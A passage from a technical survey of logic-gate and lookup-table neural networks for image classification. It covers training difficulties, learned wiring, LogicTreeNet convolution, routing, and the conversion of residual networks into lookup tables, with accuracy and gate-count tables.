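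One response is to convert the network in stages so that the rest of it can adapt. Wang and colleagues freeze convolutional gate networks one layer at a time, starting at the input, once each layer's gate probabilities have stabilised. Gerlach freezes individual nodes, using gradients to estimate when fixing a node to its most probable gate will lower the loss. In his experiments on CIFAR-10, this estimate closely matched the actual change in loss after freezing, whereas a node's certainty was a poor predictor of it. A histogram showing confident nodes is therefore poor evidence that a conversion will go well.

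### Vanishing gradients

Petersen and colleagues could train networks efficiently up to about eight to ten layers. Beyond that the gradients shrank towards zero on their way back from the output, and the early layers stopped learning. Rüttgers and colleagues trace much of the problem to the sixteen weights per node. Because gates i and 15 − i are negations of each other, they respond to an input in exactly opposite ways. The response of the whole node to its input A is

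(p₀ − p₁₅) × f₀′ + (p₁ − p₁₄) × f₁′ + … + (p₇ − p₈) × f₇′

where fᵢ′ is the rate at which fᵢ changes with A. At the start of training the probabilities are random and similar in size, so the differences are small, vary in sign and largely cancel out. If all sixteen probabilities were equal, the node would output 0.5 for any input and pass back no gradient at all. The effect multiplies from layer to layer. Rüttgers and colleagues measured an average gradient of about 10⁻³⁴ after 40 layers.

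They replace the sixteen weights with four numbers between 0 and 1, one for each row of the truth table:

output = (1 − A)(1 − B)ω₀₀ + (1 − A)Bω₀₁ + A(1 − B)ω₁₀ + ABω₁₁

The example node corresponds to ω₀₀ = 0, ω₀₁ = 0.3, ω₁₀ = 0.3 and ω₁₁ = 0.9, which again gives 0.384 for inputs of 0.9 and 0.2. After training, rounding each number to 0 or 1 gives the four bits of the truth table, in this case 0001, which is AND.

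In other cases the two ways of rounding disagree. Rüttgers and colleagues give the example of a node with a probability of 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.3 for A OR B. For the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, it outputs 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1. Rounding these four numbers gives OR, which is the closest gate. The 2022 rule picks A because A has the highest single probability, even though B and OR, which both output 1 when only B is 1, have a combined probability of 0.6.

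The new form also needs fewer numbers, and the difference grows with the number of inputs. A lookup table with six inputs needs 64 numbers instead of 2⁶⁴ weights. *LILogic Net* makes more limited use of the same redundancy. It keeps the sixteen weights but first combines them into the coefficients of 1, A, B and AB, so the program doesn't evaluate sixteen formulas separately. The example node becomes 0.3A + 0.3B + 0.3AB. Combining the weights made training on MNIST up to four times faster.

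Even with four numbers per node, the average gradient after 40 layers was only about 10⁻¹⁶ until Rüttgers and colleagues also used residual initialisation, which starts every node close to the gate that passes A through unchanged. With both changes, a network 20 times as deep as the original matched the old form's best accuracy on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of CIFAR, after 26,000 training steps instead of 222,000. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) also attributes weak gradients to stacked relaxations, but changes only the training, using an ordinary neural network as a teacher.

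### The reach of an output gate

A gate's depth limits how much of the image it can depend on. Each gate has two inputs, so a gate in layer n depends on at most 2ⁿ bits of the image. *From MNIST to ImageNet* points out that an output gate six layers deep depends on at most 64 bits. That is about 8% of a thresholded MNIST digit but 0.7% of a CIFAR-10 image with 9,216 bits. In the largest CIFAR-10 network from 2022, which has five layers and 31 thresholds, each output gate depends on at most 32 of 95,232 bits, or 0.03%.

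Together, a class's output gates can cover the whole image, but the group sum only adds up their votes. One gate can vote for "automobile" because of something near the bottom of the picture and another because of something near the top, but no gate can require both unless its few input bits happen to include both places. A single output gate would need at least fourteen layers to depend on all 9,216 bits, and the original method can efficiently train only eight to ten.

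*From MNIST to ImageNet* suggests that short reach explains why flat gate networks did well on artificial patterns of 784 bits but fell behind fully connected networks on small colour photographs with more than 100 classes. The photographs were also noisier and more varied within each class, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reach. The deep networks of Rüttgers and colleagues provide a better test. At 80 layers, twenty times the original depth, reach is no longer a practical limit, yet the extra layers brought only slight gains that faded beyond a certain depth. Rüttgers and colleagues suspect that the random wiring limited these gains, and they also blame it for the lack of benefit from extra thresholds.

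### Learning the wiring

In 2022 Petersen and colleagues kept the wiring fixed because they expected relaxing the connections too to reduce accuracy. *LILogic Net* relaxes the connections in the same way as the gates. Each input of a gate gets K random candidate connections, a softmax gives each candidate a probability, and the input is the average of the candidates' values weighted by those probabilities. After training, each input keeps only its most likely connection, so each gate in the finished circuit still has two inputs. The table shows MNIST accuracies for layers of 8,000 gates, all trained with the same augmented images.

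| Wiring | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at random | 91.48% | 94.83% | 96.83% | 97.69% |
| 8 candidates per input | 97.17% | 98.43% | 98.60% | 98.63% |
| 32 candidates per input | 98.15% | 98.63% | 98.77% | 98.72% |
| All possible connections | 98.45% | 98.62% | 97.87% | 96.81% |

In the one-layer networks, each output gate depends on only two pixels. Choosing those pixels well raised accuracy from 91.48% to 98.45%, a larger gain than three more layers of random wiring gave, so on digits, which bits a gate depends on matters more than how many. The best network in the study reached 98.95% with two layers of 16,000 gates. (The paper's introduction gives 8,000 gates for this score, but its results table lists 32,000.) On CIFAR-10, 256,000 gates reached 60.98%, about the same as the 2022 network with 1.28 million gates and fixed wiring, although some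 of the reduction in gates is due to augmentation.

In *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks*, Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues (2026) also got 98.45% on MNIST from a single layer of 8,000 gates, and 98.92% from two such layers. At first, with all connections trainable and the usual learning rate of 0.01, accuracy fell from 98% with one layer to 82% with two, 45% with three and 15% with six. Raising the learning rate to 0.1 helped most, and a straight-through estimator on the connections brought much of the remaining improvement. They also removed the two constant gates from all layers but the last, because those gates had become the most common type and block all information from earlier layers. With these changes, networks of up to ten layers trained without a significant loss of accuracy. However, the 98.45% and 98.92% scores come from simpler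 recipes that did worse beyond two layers, so a builder can't simply add layers to the best shallow network.

Considering every connection also takes a lot of memory. Kresse, Yu and Lampert (2025), in *Scalable Interconnect Learning in Boolean Networks*, calculate about 3 gigabytes for the first-layer connections of a CIFAR-10 network with 12,000 gates per layer and 30,720 input bits. They instead give each gate input eight candidate connections, which take about 1.5 megabytes, and replace the four weakest every 20 training steps. Within two hours of training, three-layer networks reached 49.8% accuracy with fixed wiring, 51.6% with eight permanent candidates, 56.1% when gradients guided the choice of replacements, and 55.9% when all connections were considered. Most of the gain thus came from trying many connections over time, which doesn't require storing them all at once.

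Wang and colleagues learn the wiring without adding weights. Each of a node's sixteen weights belongs to a combination of one gate and two inputs, and the inputs can differ between combinations. When one combination reaches a probability of 95%, the program keeps it and replaces the others with randomly drawn ones. If a node's weights settle with no combination clearly ahead, the program replaces all sixteen combinations. Compared with their fixed-wiring networks, which had the same architecture and data processing, this method raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 52.84% to 56.13% at 48,000 gates, from 59.90% to 62.84% at 512,000, and from 62.57% to 64.53% at 1.28 million.

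Researchers disagree about how many layers should learn their wiring. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose with every additional layer that did. Kresse and colleagues found that in layers of 6,000 gates or more, learning the wiring beyond the second layer raised training accuracy but lowered test accuracy, a sign of overfitting. This may be partly because they trained and froze each layer's connections before moving on to the next.

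Too many candidate connections can also lower accuracy within a single layer. *BitLogic* (2026), which trains networks of four-input lookup tables, got its best results with 8 to 16 candidates per input. Accuracy was seven to eight points lower when the whole previous layer was available to each input, because several inputs of a table often ended up with the same connection. Fixed random wiring trailed the best learned wiring by about two points in layers of 1,000 tables, but by only 0.9 points in layers of 4,000. The gains of Wang and colleagues also shrink from 3.3 points to 2.0 as the networks grow. A wide random layer probably contains many useful pairs by chance, so learned wiring helps most when the circuit has to be small.

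## Adding convolution to logic-gate networks

A gate with learned wiring still reads two particular bits of the image, so the network can't reuse it elsewhere the way a convolutional network reuses a kernel. Petersen and colleagues added convolution to gate networks in 2024 with LogicTreeNet. Their best CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 62.14% to 86.29%, partly because of fixed edge detectors.

### A tree of gates as a kernel

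The kernel in LogicTreeNet is a binary tree of gates. A tree of depth d reads 2^d bits and has 2^d − 1 gates, so a tree of depth 2 has three gates and computes

output = f₃(f₁(a₁, a₂), f₂(a₃, a₄))

The bits that the tree reads from a small window are chosen at random before training and then stay fixed. Training chooses the gates, using sixteen weights per gate as in the flat networks. The tree applies the same gates to the same positions within the window, wherever the window is on the image.

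Suppose the window is 3 by 3 pixels, and the draw assigns the middle and right pixels of the top row to a₁ and a₂, and those of the second row to a₃ and a₄. Suppose also that training selects A AND NOT B for f₁ and f₂, and AND for f₃. The kernel then outputs 1 where a dark pixel has a blank one to its right in two successive rows, which is a right-hand edge two pixels tall. The table shows the kernel's output for a 6 by 6 pixel image of a vertical stroke two pixels wide, in which every row is 0 1 1 0 0 0.

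| Columns in the window | a₁, a₂ | f₁ | a₃, a₄ | f₂ | Output f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 4 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 to 5 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 to 6 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The window also fits in four positions from top to bottom, with the same result each time, so the kernel turns the image into a 4 by 4 map with ones in the second column.

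A tree can't compute everything that a neuron with the same inputs can. Three gates with sixteen choices each give 4,096 trees, but there are 65,536 functions of four bits. One function that no tree can compute is "at least two of the four pixels are dark". f₁ would have to output whether zero, one or two of its pixels are dark, and one bit can't distinguish three cases. A neuron can compute this function by adding the four pixels and comparing the total with a threshold.

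Every kernel in LogicTreeNet is a tree of depth 3, so it reads eight bits and has seven gates. The eight bits come from only two channels. A channel is the output map of one kernel or, in the first layer, one bit of each pixel's encoding. Using only two channels makes a kernel more likely to compare the same feature in different places. Petersen and colleagues also tried trees of depth 4, but these took more than ten times the computing resources to train and, in limited tests, gave no better accuracy per gate.

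### Pooling with OR

After each convolution, LogicTreeNet replaces every 2 by 2 block of outputs with their OR. The 4 by 4 map in the example shrinks to 2 by 2, with ones in the left column. A small shift leaves the pooled map unchanged only if the feature stays within its block. If the stroke moves one pixel left, the ones move from the second column of the large map to the first, and the pooled map stays the same. If the stroke moves one pixel right, they move to the third column, and the pooled map changes.

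For bits, OR is the same as max-pooling. During training, Petersen and colleagues take the maximum of the four relaxed values, so the gradient flows back only through the largest one. The program can then discard the other intermediate values and recompute the few it needs, which cuts training memory by about 90%.

Pooling with OR could fill the feature maps with ones. If four independent bits are each 1 half the time, their OR is 1 about 94% of the time. In the second block of one network, the average relaxed value after pooling was 66.5% at the start, but training quickly lowered it to about the level of a network without pooling, although the loss function had no term for this. For the OR of four independent bits to be 1 half the time, each can be 1 only about 16% of the time, so the kernels must have become more selective.

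### Residual initialisation

The CIFAR-10 version of LogicTreeNet has twelve levels of learned gates in its kernels, followed by three ordinary layers. The original method can't train a network this deep efficiently. Petersen and colleagues found that, with random starting weights, each gate shrinks the gradient to between 10% and 20% of its size, so at most about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ of it is left after fifteen levels.

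Their remedy was residual initialisation. Gate 3, which passes A through, gets a starting weight of 5 and the other fifteen get 0. The softmax turns these weights into a probability of e⁵ / (e⁵ + 15), or about 0.908, for gate 3 and about 0.006 for each of the others. The sixteen relaxed formulas form eight pairs that each add up to 1, so the fifteen others add up to 8 − A. The node therefore starts with

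output ≈ 0.908A + 0.006 × (8 − A) ≈ 0.902A + 0.049

Each level passes back about 90% of the gradient, so 21% remains after all fifteen. Training can then replace a pass-through gate with another gate wherever that lowers the error.

The name comes from the residual connections of ordinary deep networks, which add a block's input to its output. Bits can't be added this way, but a pass-through gate has a similar effect and needs no gate in the finished circuit, only a wire. *WARP-LUTs* (2025) describes a convolutional gate network with an explicit residual connection in its convolution block, and reports that this improved training.

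The pass-through gate's starting weight has to be large enough. On MNIST, a weight of 1.5, which gives the gate a probability of 23%, led to an accuracy of 13%, hardly better than guessing. A weight of 2, which gives a probability of 33%, worked well. On the deeper CIFAR-10 network, even 2 was too small, so Petersen and colleagues recommend 5.

Residual initialisation helps shallow networks less. In Wang and colleagues' networks without convolution, it raised the accuracy of the largest CIFAR-10 network from 64.53% to 65.42% but lowered that of the larger MNIST network from 99.10% to 98.61%.

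### Network sizes and accuracy

The CIFAR-10 version of LogicTreeNet has four blocks of convolution and pooling, which shrink the maps from 32 by 32 to 2 by 2. The blocks have k, 4k, 16k and 32k kernels, where k is a width setting. Three randomly wired layers and a group sum follow. After the fourth block, a single bit can in principle depend on almost every pixel, so the network avoids the tighter limit flat networks have on how many pixels a bit can depend on.

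Sharing gates across positions makes the number of learned gates much smaller than the number of gate operations. At k = 32, the four blocks contain 1,696 kernels with a total of 11,872 gates, which carry out 802,816 operations per image. The last three layers add 71,680. Simplification then removes constants, pass-through gates and gates that nothing depends on, which reduces the total to the published figure of about 400,000.

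| Dataset | Model | Width k | Gate operations | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | S | 32 | 0.40 million | 60.38% |
| CIFAR-10 | M | 256 | 3.08 million | 71.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | B | 512 | 16.0 million | 80.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | L | 1,024 | 28.9 million | 84.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | G | 2,560 | 61.0 million | 86.29% |
| MNIST | S | 16 | 147,000 | 98.46% |
| MNIST | M | 64 | 566,000 | 99.23% |
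| MNIST | L | 256 | 1.27 million | 99.35% |

Two of the widths need correcting. The main text gives 2,048 for G, but the hyperparameter table gives 2,560, which fits the 80,000 output gates per class listed there. The same table gives 1,024 for the large MNIST network, but the reported 3,216,128 gates before simplification match a width of exactly 256.

The step from B to L shows the effect of width better than the step from M to B, which also added edge detectors and a neural-network teacher. Doubling the width from B to L added 4.8 points, while the further increase to G added only 1.3.

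Other researchers have reproduced the results for S and M. Wang and colleagues used a community version of the code and got 59.79% for S and 71.37% for M with augmented training images. Without augmentation, M reached 69.15%. Gerlach got 59% to 61% for S and 70% to 71% for M, depending on when and how he fixed the gates. In *From MNIST to ImageNet*, however, a slightly modified M reached 65.23% at the best group-sum temperature and 27.80% at the worst. Matching the published accuracy will therefore probably require tuning the training settings.

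The accuracy of small networks also depends on their random wiring. On MNIST, individual S models averaged 98.21%, with a standard deviation of 0.31 points. Petersen and colleagues trained several and used held-out training images to choose one, which scored 98.46%. For the large network, the standard deviation was only 0.06 points.

They tested their design choices by changing one at a time in model L.

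| Change to model L | Test accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.99% | |
| Tree depths 2, 2, 3, 3 in the four blocks | 84.13% | 0.86 |
| Tree depth 2 in all blocks | 83.32% | 1.67 |
| Tree depths 1, 1, 2, 2 | 82.68% | 2.31 |
| Tree depth 1 in all blocks | 80.98% | 4.01 |
| No OR pooling | 81.45% | 3.54 |
| Random (Gaussian) starting weights | 76.18% | 8.81 |
| No weight decay | 83.94% | 1.05 |
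| Eight input channels per tree instead of two | 83.53% | 1.46 |

Residual initialisation matters most, because training was unstable and didn't converge without it. Each increase in tree depth improves accuracy. Weight decay, which keeps pulling the gate weights towards zero during training, has a much smaller effect. The paper gives one accuracy per variant and no measure of spread, so the one-point differences are less certain than the larger ones.

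### Kernels with a single gate

In 2026, Wang and colleagues returned to the simplest kernel, a single gate that reads two bits from a 3 by 3 window. That choice lowered accuracy by four points in model L, but there the two bits were chosen at random. Wang and colleagues instead use the method from their flat networks, which repeatedly replaces weak combinations of gate and inputs. A kernel with sixteen combinations can test up to 32 different bits at once, and the finished kernel keeps the most promising pair.

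Layers of single gates can also avoid repeated computation. The edge kernel in the earlier example is a tree that uses three gates per position, but two single-gate layers can compute the same result with two. The first layer marks each dark pixel that has a blank pixel to its right, and the second combines each mark with the one below it. The tree computes most marks twice, once as f₂ and again as f₁ after the window moves down a row. Other kernels in the second layer can also reuse the marks, whereas the outputs of a tree's inner gates are used only within that tree.

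The network has four convolutional layers and two ordinary ones. Instead of pooling, two of the convolutional layers shrink the maps by moving their window two pixels at a time. On CIFAR-10, the largest version reached 72.09% accuracy with 1.09 million gate operations. When Wang and colleagues also froze the convolutional layers one by one during training, it reached 72.56% with 1.08 million. The table compares the final versions with the rebuilt LogicTreeNets. The last column gives the size of their generated circuit for an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable logic.

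| CIFAR-10 network | Test accuracy | Gate operations | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt LogicTreeNet-S | 59.79% | 521,000 | 49 MB |
| Rebuilt LogicTreeNet-M | 71.37% | 3.66 million | 338 MB |
| Single-gate S | 67.12% | 163,000 | 38 MB |
| Single-gate M | 70.22% | 319,000 | 76 MB |
| Single-gate L | 72.56% | 1.08 million | 267 MB |

The largest single-gate network needs less than a third as many operations as the rebuilt LogicTreeNet-M, yet its circuit is only about a fifth smaller. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues leave the group sum out of their operation counts. Petersen and colleagues estimate that counting the ones for this sum takes about seven gates per output gate. Their large MNIST network has 697,758 gates after simplification and 81,920 outputs, so the counter adds 573,440 gates, which gives the published total of 1.27 million. The largest single-gate network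 has 640,000 outputs. At the same rate, its counter would need about 4.5 million gates, four times as many as the rest of the network. Circuit size is therefore a safer basis for comparison than the operation counts.

On MNIST, the single-gate networks reached 99.31% accuracy with 130,000 operations and 99.38% with 251,000. Wang and colleagues claim up to 47 times fewer operations than earlier work, but this figure compares the smaller network with their rebuilt version of the large LogicTreeNet, which uses 6.20 million operations. They rebuilt it with a width of 1,024, four times the width that fits the original gate count. Compared with the original network's 697,758 gates, the reduction is about fivefold, or less than twofold if both totals include the counter.

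Gerlach also trained single-gate networks on CIFAR-10 and got 63% to 66% accuracy at size S and 68% to 69% at size M. These figures are somewhat lower than Wang and colleagues', but the small single-gate network still clearly beats the small LogicTreeNet. At size M, the single-gate network is two or three points worse than LogicTreeNet but has a twelfth as many gates before simplification.

It is less clear whether the results come from the kernels or the learned wiring. Wang and colleagues couldn't compare the two kernels with equally good wiring because resampling doesn't fit the fixed tree without a substantial redesign. Model L lost four points with randomly wired single gates, which suggests that the learned wiring makes such small kernels work.

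### Redundant kernels and routing

In *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, Park, Lee and colleagues argue that adding kernels eventually stops improving accuracy because the kernels become too similar. They trained networks of depth-3 trees at several widths on CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy leveled off as the networks got wider. They then measured how much the kernels in each layer differed.

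Their measure of diversity defines the distance between two gates as the number of truth-table rows in which the outputs differ. XOR differs from OR in one row and from AND in three. The distance between two trees is the sum of these counts over their seven pairs of corresponding gates, so it ranges from 0 to 28. The network's diversity is this distance averaged over all pairs of kernels in each layer, then over the layers.

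| Width | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree kernels | 3.05 | 2.50 | 2.05 | 1.86 |
| Kernels with routing | | 4.61 | 4.78 | 4.89 |

Even the highest of these values is low. Two random gates differ in two rows on average, so trees of seven random gates would score about 14. One possible explanation is residual initialisation, because gates that keep their starting function are all identical. If a share p of the gates still pass A through and the rest are random, the expected diversity is 14 × (1 − p²). This gives 3.05 when 88% of the gates pass A through and 1.86 when 93% do. Real gates aren't random, but the calculation suggests that wider networks may leave more gates unused rather than learn the same detector many times.

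The measure also ignores the wiring, so low diversity is weak evidence of redundancy. A second kernel could have the same three gates as the edge kernel but compare each pixel with the one below it. It would detect bottom edges instead of right-hand ones, yet its distance from the first kernel would be 0. Conversely, replacing f₁ with its negation and f₃ with B AND NOT A leaves the edge kernel's output unchanged, but the distance between the two versions is 6.

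Park and colleagues address this by using different kernels for different images. They divide the kernels of the last convolutional layer into groups and add a router, a small gate network that produces a set of bits for each group. During training, a softmax over the bit counts gives each group a weight, and the layer outputs the weighted average of the groups. An extra loss term penalizes the router for always choosing the same group. In the finished circuit, the group whose bits include the most ones supplies the output. The routed and ordinary kernels differed most in the gates closest to the input, so a smaller version routes only those gates and shares the rest of each tree.

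At a width of 576, the lighter version reached 70.28% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 68.56% for a network without routing. A network whose router had random, frozen gates reached 69.35%, so almost half of the gain didn't depend on learning which group suits which image.

A bigger problem is that Park and colleagues' baseline scores 2.5 points less than LogicTreeNet-M, even though it is more than twice as wide and uses 31 thresholds. LogicTreeNet-M reached 71.01% at a width of 256 with three thresholds per colour, and two independent re-runs matched it. Even the routed network scores lower than that. The same happens on MNIST, where their routed network reached 99.10% at a width of 576 and LogicTreeNet-M reached 99.23% at a width of 64. Routing may therefore be making up for weak training. The 4.8-point gain from model B to model L also shows that accuracy doesn't have to level off at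 a width of 512, at least with edge detectors and a teacher.

The CIFAR-100 results from Park and colleagues look too high. They report 58.44% without routing and 62.46% with it, only 8 to 10 points below their CIFAR-10 scores, although CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes. The modified M in *From MNIST to ImageNet* fell from 65.23% on CIFAR-10 to 30.96% on CIFAR-100. Park and colleagues added fixed edge detectors for CIFAR-100 but not for CIFAR-10, which may account for part of the difference. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, their networks reached only 10.55% to 13.35%, while the rebuilt LogicTreeNets of Wang and colleagues reached 15.17% and 21.96%. The CIFAR-100 figures are not a sound basis for comparing methods until someone reproduces them.

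Their operation count for a routed MNIST network needs similar caution. They list 11,000 Boolean operations and 98.25% accuracy. A single depth-3 kernel in the first layer fits into the image at 676 positions, which takes 4,732 gate operations before simplification. The network has at least four such kernels, so the count probably doesn't include every position.

The most favourable evidence for routing comes from very small MNIST networks. An ordinary network with 21,000 parameters reached 95.84% accuracy, and doubling its size raised this only to 96.11%. A routed network with 22,000 parameters reached 97.29%, and its estimated chip area was about 5% larger than that of the smaller ordinary network.

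## Converting a trained convolutional network into lookup tables

Gate networks that learn directly from images reach at most 86.29% on CIFAR-10, even with fixed edge detectors. Other researchers first train an ordinary network of weighted sums, then replace its neurons or layers with lookup tables. This has produced much higher accuracy but takes far more gates, and the most accurate converted networks do a lot of integer arithmetic between the tables.

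### Exact tables for neurons with few inputs

If a neuron reads only a few bits and outputs bits, a program can run it on every possible input and store the outputs in a table. *LogicNets* (2020) applies this idea to FPGAs, whose basic components are small truth tables.

*A Scalable, Interpretable, Verifiable & Differentiable Logic Gate Convolutional Neural Network Architecture* (Benamira, Guérand and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a neuron with four input bits, x₀ to x₃, and weights 10, −1, 3 and −5. The neuron outputs 1 when the weighted sum is positive.

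| x₀ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum if x₁ = 0 | Sum if x₁ = 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −5 | −6 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 1 |

The table simplifies to x₀ OR (x₂ AND NOT x₃). The formula omits x₁ because that input's weight is too small to ever change the output. The formula gives the same output as the neuron for every input, so it can replace the weights.

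An ordinary convolutional neuron with a 3 by 3 window and 128 channels has 1,152 inputs, far too many for a lookup table. In their truth-table network, TTNet, Benamira and colleagues therefore limit each filter before training to at most 16 input bits and one output bit. Between input and output, the filter can use real-valued weights and a non-linear function, with a straight-through estimator supplying the gradients. After training, a program fills in the filter's table of up to 65,536 rows in less than a millisecond.

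*Truth Table Net*, a later version of the work by Benamira, Peyrin and colleagues, reports 70.75% on CIFAR-10 with 12-bit tables and 189 million gates. Another network with 12-bit tables reached 84.63% with 1.2 billion gates, but its first layer is an ordinary convolution with floating-point weights. That layer probably accounts for much of the gain, because networks with one reached 77.5% with only 4-bit tables. On MNIST, the larger network has an accuracy of 98.32% with 188,000 gates, but this count leaves out the final layer, which would need another 2.9 million.

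In *ConvLUT*, Andronic, Weng and colleagues (2026) use smaller tables and more of them. Most of their neurons take four two-bit inputs, so each table has 2⁸ = 256 rows. Cutting a neuron down to four inputs in one step ruined the accuracy, so they remove connections in stages and retrain after each stage. Another neuron then combines the outputs of four neurons at the same position, which together can read up to 16 values. Their largest network reached 80.08% accuracy on CIFAR-10. It fills 84% of a large FPGA and classifies an image in 32 nanoseconds.

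In both TTNet and ConvLUT, the tables reproduce the trained neurons exactly, so any loss of accuracy comes from training a network whose neurons have so few inputs.

### Replacing a filter with votes

ResoLUT, a method by Fojcik and colleagues, uses lookup tables to approximate each layer of a trained residual network, the teacher, rather than reproduce it exactly. Each block of a residual network adds its output to its input, so a running sum, called the residual stream, passes through the whole network, and every block corrects it a little. The 20-layer version has an opening convolution, nine blocks of two convolutions each, and a final classifier, all of which ResoLUT replaces.

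The teachers are ordinary floating-point networks, except that each neuron in a block reads only 32 channels, which makes it easier to imitate. They are also trained with random noise to prepare them for the errors that the tables will introduce.

In the converted network, the stream holds an integer for every channel and position. A typical layer inside a block computes one output value as follows:

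1. Comparators turn each integer into a thermometer code of 15 bits. A 3 by 3 window therefore offers 135 bits per channel.
2. A tree of five tables reads 16 of these bits, all from one channel. Four tables read four bits each, and the fifth reads the outputs of those four. All five outputs count as votes.
3. A counter adds up the votes of the 256 trees that belong to the output channel, which gives a number between 0 and 1,280.
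4. A scale and an offset turn the count into an estimate of what the teacher's filter would have computed.

With n for the count, the last step is

y = a × (n − μ) / σ + b

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the count before training, and a and b are learned. Suppose that μ = 640, σ = 20, a = 0.4 and b = 0.1. A count of 700 is three standard deviations above average, so y = 0.4 × 3 + 0.1 = 1.3. If the layer is the second in its block and the stream holds 2.0 at that position, the new value is 3.3. The finished network does all this in integers by storing fractions to eight binary places. It merges the scaling, the teacher's normalisation and the addition into one multiplication, one addition and a shift of the binary digits.

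The vote count replaces the filter's weighted sum. Each tree approximates part of one channel's contribution to that sum, and only the count combines the channels. A channel that matters more to the filter gets more trees and so more votes.

### Taking the wiring from the teacher

The teacher also determines which bits each tree reads. A program uses 512 training images to compute how much each input channel contributes to each output of the teacher's layer. It then distributes the trees in proportion to how much these contributions vary. A channel with 5% of the total variation gets 13 of the 256 trees, and a channel whose weights are all zero gets none. Within a channel, the program draws bits at random but favours those that correlate strongly with the channel's contribution. It inverts bits that correlate negatively.

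In a preliminary test on the eight-layer network, random wiring lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 15.6 points. Learned wiring gained only about two to six points in flat gate networks. Wiring may matter more here because a tree has to reproduce a particular channel's contribution, which it can hardly do if it reads the wrong bits.

Training then fills in the tables one layer at a time, starting at the input. The layers before the current one are already tables and stay fixed, while those after it are still the teacher's. Each new layer therefore trains on the slightly wrong values it will receive in the finished network and can learn to correct them. The training loss measures errors in the predicted label, differences from the teacher's class probabilities, and differences from the output of the convolution that the layer replaces. Without the last of these, the eight-layer network reached 90.68%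 accuracy instead of about 92%.

Every table entry has a score between −1 and 1, and the stored bit is 1 if the score is at least 0. The network looks up these hard bits even during training, so the tables have no discretisation gap. The gradient update adjusts the score of the entry that each table has just used. The program also checks how the table's output would change if each input bit were flipped, and passes this difference back to the earlier tables.

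*Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* also uses a teacher, but without replacing layers, and its experiments cover only tabular data. ResoLUT takes much more from its teacher, including the layout, the wiring and a target for every layer.

### Accuracy and the gap to the teacher

The table shows the results with the standard number of trees. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the photographs here are reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

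| Dataset | Layers | Teacher | ResoLUT | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 93.42% | 92.32% | 1.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 96.81% | 95.59% | 1.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 96.98% | 95.01% | 1.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 56 | 97.10% | 95.11% | 1.99 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 73.26% | 71.21% | 2.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 81.20% | 78.16% | 3.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 | 81.67% | 78.21% | 3.46 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56 | 83.44% | 78.87% | 4.57 |
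| ImageNet, 64 px | 20 | 50.87% | 48.35% | 2.52 |
| ImageNet, 64 px | 32 | 54.58% | 51.08% | 3.50 |
| ImageNet, 64 px | 56 | 58.30% | 53.69% | 4.61 |

With twice as many trees, the 20-layer network reached 95.66% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a gain of 0.07 points. That gain is about as large as the variation between training runs, so extra trees no longer help much on this dataset.

The gap grows with depth on all three datasets because each approximate layer adds some error. A deeper network is still worth converting if its teacher improves by more than the extra conversion loss. On ImageNet, the teacher improves by 7.4 points between 20 and 56 layers, far more than that loss. On CIFAR-10, it improves by only 0.3 points, so the converted network is best at 20 layers.

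The residual stream slows the growth of the errors. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-100, a 32-layer teacher with residual connections lost 3.2 points in conversion, while one without them lost 5.0. At eight layers, the connections made no real difference. Fojcik and colleagues also added a counting stream to LILogic Net, the flat gate network with learned wiring. The stream raised the MNIST accuracy of an eight-layer version from 61.6% to 97.8%. On CIFAR-10, it kept a six-layer version from falling to chance, but that version still scored lower than a single layer.

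ResoLUT's accuracy is good evidence that tables and counters can represent an accurate image classifier, but much weaker evidence that a network built from them could learn one from images. Fojcik and colleagues report that most of their gains came from better teachers, and the best teachers learned from a group of four larger networks.

### Thirteen billion gate operations

The 20-layer network needs 13.3 billion gate operations to classify one CIFAR-10 image, about 218 times the 61 million needed by Petersen and colleagues' largest LogicTreeNet. Smaller versions need far fewer operations.

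| Network | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Gate operations per image |
|---|---|---|
| LogicTreeNet-G | 86.29% | 0.061 billion |
| TTNet with a floating-point first layer | 84.63% | 1.2 billion |
| ResoLUT, 8 layers, ⅛ of the trees, optimised | 90.04% | 0.67 billion |
| ResoLUT, 20 layers, ⅛ of the trees | 91.99% | 1.94 billion |
| ResoLUT, 20 layers, ¼ of the trees | 94.16% | 3.49 billion |
| ResoLUT, 20 layers | 95.59% | 13.3 billion |
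| ResoLUT, 20 layers, twice the trees | 95.66% | 25 billion |

Accepting 94% accuracy therefore reduces the number of operations to about a quarter. The optimised eight-layer version fits on an FPGA and processes 189,000 images per second. It still uses eleven times as many operations as the largest LogicTreeNet, and its accuracy is 3.75 percentage points higher.

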